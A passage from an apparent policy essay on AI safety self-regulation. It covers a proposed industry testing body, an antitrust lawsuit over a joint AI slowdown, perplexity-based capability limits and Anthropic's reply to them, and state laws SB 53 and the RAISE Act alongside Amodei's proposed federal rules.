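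The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Washington had abruptly shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month before, which gave them a reason to want predictable rules. Amodei agreed that the government should oversee testing but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft.

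A shared body would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, and it would have a common standard to apply, which Responsible Care's auditors lacked. But FINRA works because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a developer that failed a test could release its model anyway. He hopes developers will take part because being tested marks them as important, a badge like those environmental clubs offer. That badge might attract a young company but would do less to keep an established one that expected to fail.

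Hassabis also wants the tests to cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, but he does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Once the law required testing before sale, the tests would at least cover Chinese models sold in the United States. Models that anyone can download would still be hard to keep out.

He hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. The September accord didn't create it.

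### When rivals agree to slow down

A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, without raising competition law problems, but an agreement among rivals to slow down does raise them. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

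American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may copy a rival, even by raising prices after it does, as long as each decides separately. The subscribers therefore have to show an agreement. Chief executives' public endorsements of each other's essays are weak evidence of one, since people can share an opinion without making a deal, but a court could give the endorsements more weight if the companies then delayed their models by the same length of time.

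Good intentions might not protect a real agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering, in effect a race to the bottom. The Court refused to consider the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the society should take its argument to the legislature.

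Setting a safety standard carries less legal risk than limiting output, because a standard can leave companies free to compete in every other way. The accord's regular meetings to discuss good practice are probably low-risk, but an agreement by six companies to train no larger models until 2028 almost certainly would not be. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and asked for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks. Sam Altman replied that companies do not need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

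The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, since companies could use an exemption to shut out smaller rivals or keep prices up. Regulators can quickly issue guidance on which talks the government considers harmless, but it only describes how officials intend to use their own powers. Guidance wouldn't have stopped the September lawsuit, because private customers brought it, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about attacks or for shared tests. Companies would need either an act of Congress or a supervised body like FINRA for a joint slowdown, since American courts have sometimes held that close federal supervision of securities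 markets displaces antitrust law.

The limits on AI's abilities that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 would test these boundaries. They want developers to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest measuring abilities by perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives a probability of one quarter to each word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words.

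A single number would be attractive in a pledge because an outsider could check it in hours with a fresh sample of text, whereas assessing a company's whole safety programme takes months.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered four days later in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers improve models in a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected the limit to push all developers to do so.

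Kaplan's objection is convincing for a limit based on perplexity, but it applies less to one based on several measures, including how long a task a model can complete alone. However, adding measures gives the parties more to argue about and removes the easy check that made the proposal attractive. The exchange was at least a useful example of rivals competing in public over how to measure danger, though neither company has to keep to a limit yet.

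### What lawmakers took from the pledges

Some pledges have become law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. It also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, so a California prosecutor doesn't have to argue about what customers relied on. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company signing computing deals worth billions, though an official finding that it had lied might hurt it more.

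California's SB 53 covers companies that never publish a framework, such as the six that signed the Seoul commitments and had none by the end of 2025, but only if they are large enough and within the state's reach. It leaves the framework's content to the company, which may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it didn't prevent the change.

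New York's RAISE Act went further at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter.

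The two states mostly required what the leading companies already did, which was to publish a framework, describe the tests and explain changes. They left out the rarer and costlier practices. Politics probably explains part of this, if Amodei is right that Anthropic pushed for a stronger SB 53. But Anthropic had itself mostly asked for transparency laws until 2026, arguing that the risks were too unclear for precise rules, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It also backed a transparency bill in Illinois.

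In June 2026, Amodei said transparency was no longer enough, pointing to what the Mythos model could do to computer security. Anthropic proposed binding rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's November essay condensed the proposal into five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. The table compares them with SB 53 and with what the most transparent developers already do.

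| Principle | Voluntary practice by late 2026 | SB 53 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic's Risk Reports, which include some internal models | A public framework and reports on new models | Required when training or internal use of a frontier model begins, as well as at release |
| Testing and audits | Companies choose their own testers | Companies describe any use of outside testers | Required, by the government or testers it approves; officials can block a model |
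| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on access | None | Required, with access close to an employee's |
| Wait before a model helps to build its successor | 14 days at Anthropic | None | 60 to 90 days, which officials could extend |
| Safety standards that rise with ability | Each company's own thresholds | Each company's own thresholds | Officials can stop training or release if a model falls short |

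Four of the five rows turn something Anthropic already does into a stricter duty. The theory of a race to the top predicts that a leader will want this. Such a law would also be easier for Anthropic to follow than for most of its competitors. Amodei's own view of pledges, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they have enough force. He can't see how to write a risk report requirement that xAI, Meta or Anthropic couldn't satisfy on paper if they wanted to. He also notes that the major developers already test their models before release and bring in outsiders, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block a model therefore matters most, and a developer can't give an outsider that power through a pledge it is free to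 withdraw.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that some safety experts argue Amodei's rules wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

A federal law could also lower standards if it overrode stricter state laws. The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have replaced so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. If Congress follows Amodei's November proposal, a state can still turn a good new voluntary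 practice into law. Under the October draft, companies and states would often have had to persuade Congress first.
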